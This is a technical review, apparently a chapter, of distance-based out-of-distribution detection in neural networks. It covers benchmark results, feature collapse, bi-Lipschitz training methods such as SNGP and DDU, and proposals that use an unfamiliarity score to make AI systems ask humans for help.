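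The researchers picked the 64 classes to be varied and difficult, so they aren't a random sample of what a system might meet. The results are best used to compare detectors, not to predict error rates in use. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the classes for five of the 26 classifiers the researchers tested.

| Network | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
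|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 62.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 51.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 51.1% | 62.8% | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| ViT-B, not pretrained | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 77.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained ViT was the best combination, but the same distance did worse than plain softmax confidence on three of these five networks. The pretrained networks were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, many of which overlap with NINCO's. This overlap might have given them an unfair advantage, but they showed no clear extra benefit on the overlapping classes.

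Even the best combination failed badly on some classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, mostly as bagels, although it rejected every sweet pea. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet identified 92% of the seals as fur seals, so it was possible to recognise them.

### Seventeen synthetic tests

NINCO includes 17 sets of 400 artificial images each. Four sets are flat colour (black, white, random greys and random colours) and four are coloured stripes. Another four are various kinds of pixel noise, including ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled, and the last five are blurred noise and blobs. *In or Out?* recommends counting failures on these sets rather than including the results in any average. It uses a 10% rule, which Müller and Hein later applied to Mahalanobis++.

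The Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis detectors each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. A simpler score, the cosine of the angle between an input's features and the closest class mean, did so on only seven. Cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, so its better results fit the explanation that blank images look typical because their feature vectors are short.

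Very similar tests can give opposite results. On a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 3% of the images in random single colours and 100% of the black, white and grey ones. A test with only the random colours would have missed the failure that a dead camera is most likely to trigger. Once resized, 400 black images are identical inputs, so testing on them amounts to a single trial and the result can only be 0% or 100%.

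A detector that passes the synthetic tests can still miss other out-of-distribution inputs. With the pretrained SwinV2-B, the nearest-neighbour detector passed all 17 tests and the Mahalanobis detector failed 13, but both accepted about 62% of the out-of-distribution images in NINCO.

### When a corrupted input scores as more typical

Real equipment faults are usually less extreme than a black frame. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and hospitals differ in their amplifiers, filters and reference electrodes. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered held-out recordings in five ways and tested whether detectors could tell them from the originals. Both versions come from the same patients, so the groups differ only in the alteration.

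They trained one classifier on each of two hospital datasets. TUAB has recordings labelled normal or abnormal, and CAUEEG has healthy patients, patients with mild impairment and patients with dementia. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC. Arrows run from the mildest version of an alteration to the most severe, but the three changes of reference aren't ordered by severity.

| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
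|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrodes | 0.786 to 0.851 | 0.845 to 0.925 |
| Electrodes in the wrong order | 0.583 → 0.775 | 0.604 → 0.799 |
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.548 → 0.654 | 0.544 → 0.640 |
| Fast activity filtered out | 0.500 → 0.541 | 0.501 → 0.519 |
| Slow activity filtered out | 0.348 → 0.285 | 0.263 → 0.153 |

The detector was good at detecting a changed reference but could barely detect the loss of fast activity. It was systematically wrong about the loss of slow activity, scoring recordings as more typical the more severely they were altered. The average AUROC over all fifteen conditions, about 0.59 on both datasets, hides these differences and makes the detector look weak but harmless.

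An AUROC of 0.153 rules out feature collapse, since collapsed features would give 0.5. The distance separated the two groups quite well, but it was usually smaller for the out-of-distribution inputs. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.847 but cut the best AUROC from 0.925 to 0.075. Bomatter and Gouk don't test the cause. Filtering out slow activity weakens the signal, so the feature vectors may have become shorter and moved towards a class mean, as with the blank image.

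A missed alteration matters if it makes the classifier less accurate. On TUAB, accuracy was 80.5% on the original recordings and 67.5% on an equal mix of originals and recordings at twice the expected sampling rate. Accuracy on the altered half must have been about 54%, hardly better than guessing between two labels. Bomatter and Gouk added a detector built on a separate generative model trained to turn random noise into EEG recordings. The detector runs that model backwards and flags a recording if the resulting noise doesn't look random. Rejecting the flagged recordings, about half of the mix, raised accuracy on the rest to 80.7%. Rejecting recordings with low softmax confidence raised it only to 69.3%.

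The threshold also worked fairly well on new patients. It was set for a 1% false alarm rate on validation data and produced a rate of 1.5% on the new patients' unaltered recordings.

### Telling collapse from an underweighted difference

Once a test has turned up a failure, a second experiment can help to locate it:

1. Collect the features that the detector uses, for ID inputs and for the OOD inputs it missed, and label them as ID or OOD.
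2. Train a linear classifier on part of this collection to tell the two groups apart.
3. Measure the classifier's AUROC on the rest, and compare it with the detector's.

Researchers call a classifier that has seen labelled OOD examples an oracle, because a real detector would not have those examples. If the oracle can't separate in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs, the likely fault is feature collapse, and the remedy is to change the features by retraining, using an earlier layer or adding a second network. If the oracle separates them but the detector doesn't, the features contain the difference but the detector's distance gives it too little weight, and a better distance might capture it.

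The held-out part is essential because a linear classifier with 2,048 features can almost always split up to 2,049 inputs perfectly, even if their labels are random. A high score on the training part is therefore no evidence of a real difference.

A linear classifier can also miss a difference that a distance would detect. Suppose the ID inputs lie at −1 and 1 on a single feature, and the OOD inputs lie at 0. No single cut-off separates them, and a linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. The nearest-neighbour distance is about 0 for every ID input and 1 for every OOD input, so its AUROC is 1. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network, is therefore worth trying in the same experiment before concluding that the features are at fault.

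The other limit, which is harder to overcome, is that the experiment needs examples of the OOD inputs, and its result applies only to similar inputs. That result may even depend on a trivial difference between the two datasets, such as image compression.

### What the oracle found on ImageNet

Li and colleagues applied this test to ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. For OOD data, they used Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of unseen classes. Even the oracle could not fully separate ID from OOD features on ImageNet-OOD. They call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error that no feature-based method can avoid.

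That goes too far, because the oracle was linear and a distance-based detector can outperform a linear classifier. Contamination may also have inflated the figure for Textures. About a quarter of its images show ImageNet classes, and no classifier should separate a zebra in one dataset from a zebra in the other.

They next measured how much unhelpful directions hurt the Mahalanobis detector's performance. For each OOD dataset, they pooled the ID and OOD features, found the directions along which the pooled features varied most, and recomputed the distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

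The two measurements split a detector's error into parts. Suppose the Mahalanobis AUROC is 0.80, the best choice of directions gives 0.91 and the oracle gives 0.94. Then 0.11 of the error comes from unhelpful directions, 0.03 from other faults in the distance, and 0.06 from features that the oracle cannot tell apart.

The 10-point gain could not be achieved in practice, because choosing the directions required the OOD data. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount unhelpful directions using ID data alone, brought little or no improvement for the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

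Training on OOD examples had the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines.

Results improved slowly with network size. The largest network tested, a DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD because its features for some in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were indistinguishable. The best available detector performed much worse than the oracle.

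The paper's clearest example of overlap comes from a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A plot of the two main directions in feature space puts the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. The dogs could still differ from the cats in other directions, and an oracle for the dogs would have shown whether they do.

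### Is distance the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. A distance-based detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Training a network on ID classes does nothing to ensure that inputs from a different source have unusual features, or that only those inputs do. They argue that neither adjusting the score nor using a larger model can fix this mismatch.

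The argument is right that OOD detection can't be guaranteed to work. Two inputs with the same features get the same score, and the ID data alone can't determine which directions will matter for an unseen OOD input. Bomatter and Gouk regard their EEG results as support for this view, and the reversed ranking of filtered recordings is the kind of failure we would expect if it is correct.

The case against using distances at all is weaker. Janiak and colleagues compared detectors on twelve vision transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, averaging over five OOD datasets. The highest softmax probability had an FPR95 of 52.7%, compared with 40.1% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 37.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Some of the remaining false positives may not be errors, because the OOD images may contain familiar objects. The datasets included Textures and the hard part of SSB. If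 all five contained as many familiar objects as *In or Out?* counted, a perfect detector would still have had an average FPR95 of about 14%.

Results on medical images are similar. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, who ran 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that feature-based methods beat probability-based ones in most scenarios. They suggest that feature-based methods do better on medical tasks because these have fewer classes and less varied images. This is hard to reconcile with the trouble that networks trained on a single domain had with digits, unless the medical test sets differed from the training data in ways that the networks' features still captured.

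The oracle results count partly against the pessimistic reading. If choosing better directions recovers most of the loss on vision transformers, their features contain much of the necessary information. The remaining problem is finding those directions without OOD examples. Engineers can supply examples of a fault they can anticipate and simulate, such as a wrong filter setting, and choose a distance accordingly, but they can't do this for an input nobody has thought of.

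### Which feature geometries go with success

The two properties of ID features that Janiak and colleagues used to set the strength of normalisation also help predict how well a Mahalanobis detector will work on a given network. Accuracy is a poor predictor, since networks whose ImageNet accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points often detected OOD images about equally well.

One of the two properties is the local dimension, m, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it, and on a plane it quadruples the number. The estimate at each point uses the distances r_1 to r_k to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 50:

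m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(r_j / r_k)].

The first measure differs from the effective rank, which describes the spread of the whole dataset at once. The second, s, describes how steeply the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each direction's variance, plotted against that direction's rank by variance.

Across networks, a smaller product m × |s| was associated with a lower FPR95 for both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance. A gentle slope (small |s|) can therefore offset a high local dimension m. For example, m = 40 with |s| = 0.005 gives the same product, 0.2, as m = 20 with |s| = 0.01.

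Tuning the normalisation with this product lowered the average FPR95 only modestly, to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for full normalisation and 37.2% for none. The rule also holds less consistently within a single network than across networks. As the normalisation varied, the product usually rose to a peak and fell again, but for some ViTs it dipped and recovered. The tuning used the most pronounced turning point in either case, so the chosen setting was sometimes where the product was largest.

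A correlation across a few dozen combinations of network and test set can help someone choose between networks, but not predict which inputs the chosen network will miss, because two networks with the same product may have discarded different information.

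## Training a network to keep distant inputs apart

One remedy for feature collapse is to constrain training so that the network keeps differences between inputs that the training loss alone does not require it to keep. Most of these methods date from 2020 to 2022, and they require retraining the network.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A network's feature map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive numbers L1 and L2 such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

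L1·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L2·d(x, x′).

Here d is a distance between raw inputs, and the double bars denote length in feature space. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, because two inputs that are 1,000 apart must have features at least 1,000·L1 apart. The upper bound prevents small input changes, such as faint noise, from causing large changes in the features. An upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

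Most of the methods rely on residual blocks, the units that make up ResNets and transformers. A block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small group of trainable layers. Suppose that g multiplies any distance by at most c, with c below 1. The outputs for x and x′ then differ by (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)), and the second part is at most c times as long as the first. If the two parts point in opposite directions, at least 1 − c of the original distance remains. If they point in the same direction, the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + c. Therefore

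(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

The factors multiply from block to block, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) show in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, the ratio of feature distance to input distance is guaranteed to lie between 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and 1.5¹⁰, about 58. Two pairs of inputs with the same distance between their members could therefore have feature distances that differ by a factor of up to about 59,000.

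If every block halves x2, which c = 0.5 allows, the novel input (3, 1000) has features of about (3, 1) after ten blocks. As in the earlier example of near collapse, the Mahalanobis distance would detect what remains of x2, but the Euclidean distance would not. The bounds also allow the blocks to stretch x2 within its usual range and compress it beyond that range, in which case the Mahalanobis distance could miss the input too.

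A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee. With c = 0.1, the range for ten blocks is 0.35 to 2.6. But each block can then do little more than copy its input, and Liu and colleagues warn that such a strict limit makes the network less accurate.

### A penalty on the gradient

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 classifier, which measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centre, is called DUQ, for deterministic uncertainty quantification. It computes a similarity K_c between an input and the centre of each class c, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. To discourage collapse, training adds the penalty

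λ(‖∇ΣK_c‖² − 1)²,

where ∇ΣK_c is the gradient of the summed similarities with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how quickly the sum changes as the input changes. The penalty is two-sided, so it punishes a gradient that is too small as well as one that is too large. In a toy example, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that a one-sided penalty on large gradients left the network confident far from the data.

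The penalty doesn't enforce the lower bound, though. A function that outputs x1 and doesn't depend on x2 has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty. The gradient of a single number has one direction at each input, and the penalty doesn't prevent the network from being insensitive to changes at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

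The penalty improved DUQ's detection in a test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers. With the same ResNet-18 design, the AUROC was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax classifier scored 0.906, so about two thirds of the improvement only brought DUQ level with that classifier. A stronger penalty did not always improve detection further. In a test with pictures of clothing as training data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 0.948 with no penalty, 0.955 at λ = 0.05 and 0.934 at λ = 1.

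The penalty also slows training, because training has to differentiate the gradient itself. With the penalty, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 103 seconds instead of 27. The penalty may not scale well either. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this failure to the penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation.

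### Spectral normalisation and a distance-aware output

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm at every training step and scales the weights down if it exceeds a chosen limit. For example, if the limit is 2 and the norm is 4, it halves all the weights. If g is a single layer with a standard activation function, limiting the spectral norm to c ensures that g increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of c, as the argument for residual blocks requires. If g has several layers, the limit for g is the product of the layers' limits.

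*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and Padhy, 2020) combined spectral normalisation with a new output layer in a method called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). An ordinary softmax layer gives more confident predictions as features move away from the boundary between classes, even in regions without training data. SNGP replaces it with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is supposed to grow with distance from the training features. High uncertainty moves the class probabilities closer to equal.

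The 2022 paper tested the two changes separately, with ten training runs for each version. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD inputs.

| Training data and OOD data | Neither change | Spectral normalisation only | New output only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
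| Supported and unsupported chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA of known and unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, nearly all the improvement came from the new output layer. Spectral normalisation made no clear difference. Its largest gain, 0.011 on CIFAR-100, was smaller than the variation between runs. If feature collapse had been the main problem in these networks, preventing it should have helped more. But the image scores are based on softmax probabilities, so they don't show how spectral normalisation would affect a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector on the same features.

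Spectral normalisation did raise the AUROC on chatbot requests, where the network was BERT, a transformer, by about 0.03 with either output layer. The bi-Lipschitz guarantee is a doubtful explanation for this gain, because a transformer's attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the input. Limiting the weights therefore does not by itself limit how much those layers can stretch a distance.

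### Why SNGP's uncertainty can shrink far from the data

An exact Gaussian process compares each new input with every training input, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates the process with a fixed number of random cosine functions of the features, 1,024 in the main experiments. The model learns a weight for each function, and its uncertainty about an input comes from its uncertainty about these weights.

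The problem is that a wave doesn't fade with distance. Suppose the model has only one wave, φ(z) = √2·cos(wz + b). In a regression with N training points, the variance at a new point z is

φ(z)² / (1 + the sum of φ(z_i)² over the training points).

The average value of φ² is about 1, so the variance is at most about 2/(1 + N), however far z is from the data. This limit is 0.002 with 1,000 training points and 0.000002 with a million. With 1,024 waves, the variance takes more data to shrink, but for any fixed number of waves, enough training points will make it tiny even at distant inputs.

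In a 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP on a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high when it was trained on 1,000 points, but with a million points it was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where it had data.

Classification should slow the decline, because SNGP weights each training input by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so confidently classified inputs count for little. SNGP divides each class score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. If v still approaches zero, the output becomes an ordinary softmax probability that contains no information about distance. In a two-class problem, a score of 4 gives a probability of 86% when v = 10 and 98% when v = 0.

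### DUE and DDU

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), avoids the problem with a different approximation. It summarises the training data with a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points, and computes an input's similarity to each. These similarities fade with distance, so uncertainty far from the data stays high however large the training set is. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10.

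DUE also limits how much batch normalisation can stretch distances, whereas SNGP limits only the convolution layers. Batch normalisation rescales the activations of most image networks during training. In ordinary Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it stretched 95% of channels, some by a factor of up to about 12.

The largest improvement reported for these constraints was in one deep kernel method, whose AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.498 to 0.959. But the network also changed, from a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, to a Wide ResNet. Much of the gain could come from that change, because a Wide ResNet with a softmax output and no spectral normalisation scored 0.932.

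DUE doesn't have a formal guarantee either. Its spectral limit was 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the argument for residual blocks requires a limit below 1. Once the limit reaches 1, a block can learn g(x) = −x, which makes its output, x + g(x), zero for every input.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, has a simpler design and is the closest of these methods to a Mahalanobis detector. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then scores inputs using a density based on one Gaussian per class. Each class has its own covariance matrix, whereas the standard Mahalanobis detector uses one matrix for all classes.

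With Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, DDU detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.937 for DUQ and 0.944 for softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.977 but needed about five times the computation. On CIFAR-100, which is much closer to the training data, DDU scored only slightly higher than SNGP (0.913 against 0.911). These results are good evidence for measuring density in feature space instead of relying on a special output layer, but weaker evidence for the constraint, because the softmax baseline differs from DDU in both its training and its score.

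### A network with fewer features than pixels

The networks in these experiments can't be bi-Lipschitz. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n dimensions satisfies the condition for all inputs. The argument for residual blocks assumes that the input and output have the same number of dimensions, but image classifiers reduce that number. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the Wide ResNet used in DUE reduces them to 640 features.

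At any image, there are at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. A step of length ε in one of these directions moves the features by an amount proportional to ε². Such directions also exist at each new image, so the steps can continue until the image has moved a total distance C. This takes C/ε steps, so the features move by a total amount proportional to C·ε. Halving ε halves this amount while C stays the same, so no positive lower bound L1 can hold for every pair of images.

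The theorem covers every possible arrangement of pixels, so a network might still preserve distances between natural images. Smith and colleagues partly explain how it could. Image networks lose dimensions mainly through downsampling, which is equivalent to computing a layer at full resolution and then discarding, for example, every second row and column. This removes fine detail but keeps broad shapes and shading, the low-frequency part of the image.

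A residual block with c below 1 provably preserves low-frequency distances to some degree, provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images. The result extends to a whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the difference between the activations at every intermediate layer. By this account, a black frame from a dead camera should remain distinct from photographs, since the difference is broad and smooth. The guarantee is weaker for pixel noise because most of its energy is in high frequencies. A network that reduces the resolution fourfold in each direction keeps only a sixteenth of the frequencies.

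In tests of small Wide ResNets on pictures of clothing, the proof's assumption often failed. Low frequencies dominated the differences between the original images in 86% of cases, but dominated the differences at later layers in only about 18% to 54%. The conclusion held more often than the assumption. With a spectral limit below 1, g shrank the low-frequency distance in every case checked, as the lower bound requires. With limits of 3 to 9, it did so in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the block.

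However, the figure was also between 86% and 100% in networks without spectral normalisation. The analysis may explain why residual networks keep coarse differences, but it gives little reason to think that the usual limits of 3 to 6 add much. The pairs also came from the same dataset, whereas a detector must preserve the difference between a familiar image and a novel one.

Smith and colleagues also constructed failures by changing an image step by step while holding its features nearly constant. This search found images far from the original in pixels but close to it in features. Adding filters that removed fine detail after every block stopped the search from finding such low-frequency changes, but made the classifier much less accurate.

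### Which distance should the network preserve?

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network preserves only the input distance its designers chose. For images, spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between pixel values. Suppose a greyscale X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05, which a viewer might not notice, moves the image by 0.05 × 224 = 11.2. Changing a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5, as a small metal object might, moves it by only 0.5 × 10 = 5. A network that preserved pixel distance exactly would treat the brighter X-ray as more unusual.

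Text has the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while many other changes of wording preserve it. They distinguish distance in meaning, which they call "semantic" distance, from the surface distance that a constraint acts on, and acknowledge that the relation between the two varies across inputs.

They reply that strict preservation is neither possible nor desirable, and that partial preservation may be enough. A detector needs only the pixel differences that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They suggest adjusting the spectral limit to balance sensitivity against accuracy, and using data augmentation to teach the network which changes matter. Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its inputs, such as rotated or recoloured photographs with their original labels, so that it learns to ignore those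 alterations.

In tests with the new output layer and no spectral normalisation, the augmentation method AugMix raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.835 to 0.855 for those trained on CIFAR-100. Both gains were larger than those from spectral normalisation. But augmentation depends on someone knowing in advance which changes are harmless. A network trained to ignore changes in colour may also ignore a camera fault that distorts colour.

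A detector can work without a bi-Lipschitz guarantee, as the reply says. But its designer must still identify the relevant directions, and the training data can't determine which those are, as the example of the medical measurement and the distant planet's temperature showed. Teacher-guided training, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses a pretrained network's features instead of pixel distance to decide which differences to keep.

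Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024) argue in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* that the constraint itself can cause collapse. They cite a theorem that a function's outputs on Gaussian inputs concentrate more tightly around their mean as the function's upper Lipschitz constant gets smaller. This doesn't establish the kind of collapse that matters for detection, because dividing all the features by ten makes the constant ten times smaller and the outputs ten times more concentrated, but leaves the ranking of distances unchanged.

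Their alternative drops the constraint and compares the features with learned reference vectors, called prototypes. They report better results than earlier single-network methods. But their proof that the new features are "distance preserving" establishes only an upper bound, which a constant function would also satisfy.

### Performance when conditions change gradually

Most of these experiments test whether a detector can separate two datasets. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the uncertainty score separates a network's correct predictions from its mistakes as conditions get worse, which is closer to what a fallback needs. They added noise, blur and other corruptions to CIFAR images and Cityscapes street photographs, and used the driving simulator CARLA to reduce the light and increase the rain. For the street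 scenes, the network had to label every pixel.

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. The methods in the last two rows make more than one prediction per input. Dropout repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, and an ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
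|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU, which did very well on house numbers, did worse than plain softmax entropy in all four tests. In the simulator it was slightly worse than chance. SNGP did better than softmax entropy in three tests and matched it in the simulator, although the paper's text describes SNGP as consistently better. DUQ scored 0.773 on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100 or the street photographs.

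These results are consistent with DDU's success at OOD detection. A rainy street may be far from the training data and still be easy to label, so a score that correctly marks it as unfamiliar will do poorly on this test. Postels and colleagues similarly note that features contain information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. SNGP has an advantage here because its score also reflects the class probabilities. Still, a system that stops whenever DDU marks a scene as unfamiliar would often stop when its predictions were right and continue when they were wrong.

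Preserving distance may not be what makes these scores work, because a stronger constraint does not generally improve them. Postels and colleagues varied its strength on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees and found no clear improvement for DUQ, SNGP or DDU. A stronger penalty tended to make DUQ's score worse. They suspect that Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful enough. Only MIR, which trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, clearly benefited from a stronger constraint. It still did worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 and on both kinds of street scene.

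Researchers still use these methods. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, includes both DUQ and DDU and describes DDU's feature map as approximately bi-Lipschitz. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), describes such methods as attractive when a system must respond quickly, because they need only one pass through one network. It also repeats Postels and colleagues' warning that the methods' reliability depends on the network design and the details of training.

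## Using distance from the training data to trigger caution

Some proposals for AI safety would use an unfamiliarity score to decide when a system should stop acting on its own. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda along these lines. Its motivation is that many AI systems behave well in training and then fail when conditions change. For example, neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In 2018 a self-driving car hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

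Plaut considers three ways to handle unfamiliar situations without detecting them, and finds each insufficient. Developers could try to cover every situation in training, but new ones keep arising. They could try to train a system that always generalises correctly, but the training data may not determine what is correct. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on counters holding only mugs and ingredients might find a vase in its way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could also have people check every action, but this would take too many people, and they might react too slowly. Plaut instead proposes that the system recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask a person for help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

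If the system uses distance to recognise unfamiliar situations, three things must go right:

1. The novel situation produces a large distance.
2. The alarm sounds while there is still time to prevent harm.
3. The fallback is safe in that situation.

The system's overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose the detector flags 42% of dangerous novel situations, 90% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then prevents harm in 95% of cases. The system prevents harm in 0.42 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 36%, of the dangerous situations. A perfect fallback would raise this only to 38%.

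A safe fallback isn't always available, though. A robot that reads gauges can safely stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't, and pulling over may require the camera whose failure set off the alarm.

### A rule for asking that comes with a guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the theoretical case for this approach. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trial and error, which is unsuitable when a single error can be irreparable. In the paper's model, an agent receives T inputs one at a time. For each input, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

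Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Small risks add up, so a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 steps gives a product of only 0.37. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

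The key assumption is local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, there must be a constant L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

In other words, if the mentor would take an action on a similar input, that action is almost as safe here as the mentor's own choice. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. At random steps, ask the mentor regardless of the input, and use the answer to lower the weight of candidate policies that disagree with it.
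2. At other steps, draw a candidate policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Among stored inputs on which the mentor took that same action, find the nearest. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, ask the mentor and store the answer. Here n is the number of input dimensions and ε is a small number that depends on T.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The third step limits how much payoff the agent can lose from a mistake. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has already taken the same action on some input at most ε^(1/n) away. Local generalisation then implies that the agent's payoff is at most L·ε^(1/n) below the mentor's. The weighting in the first step limits the number of mistakes, and multiplying the two limits gives a bound on regret.

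This rule is stricter than an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector because it compares the input only with stored inputs where the mentor took the action the policy now proposes. If a car's policy proposes driving on but the mentor braked on all the nearby stored inputs, the rule triggers a request for help. An ordinary detector would not, because the input is close to stored ones.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of steps T grows, the share of steps at which the agent asks for help approaches zero. So does its expected regret, which measures how much less safe the agent is than its mentor over the whole run. Because this guarantee is only relative to the mentor, an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too.

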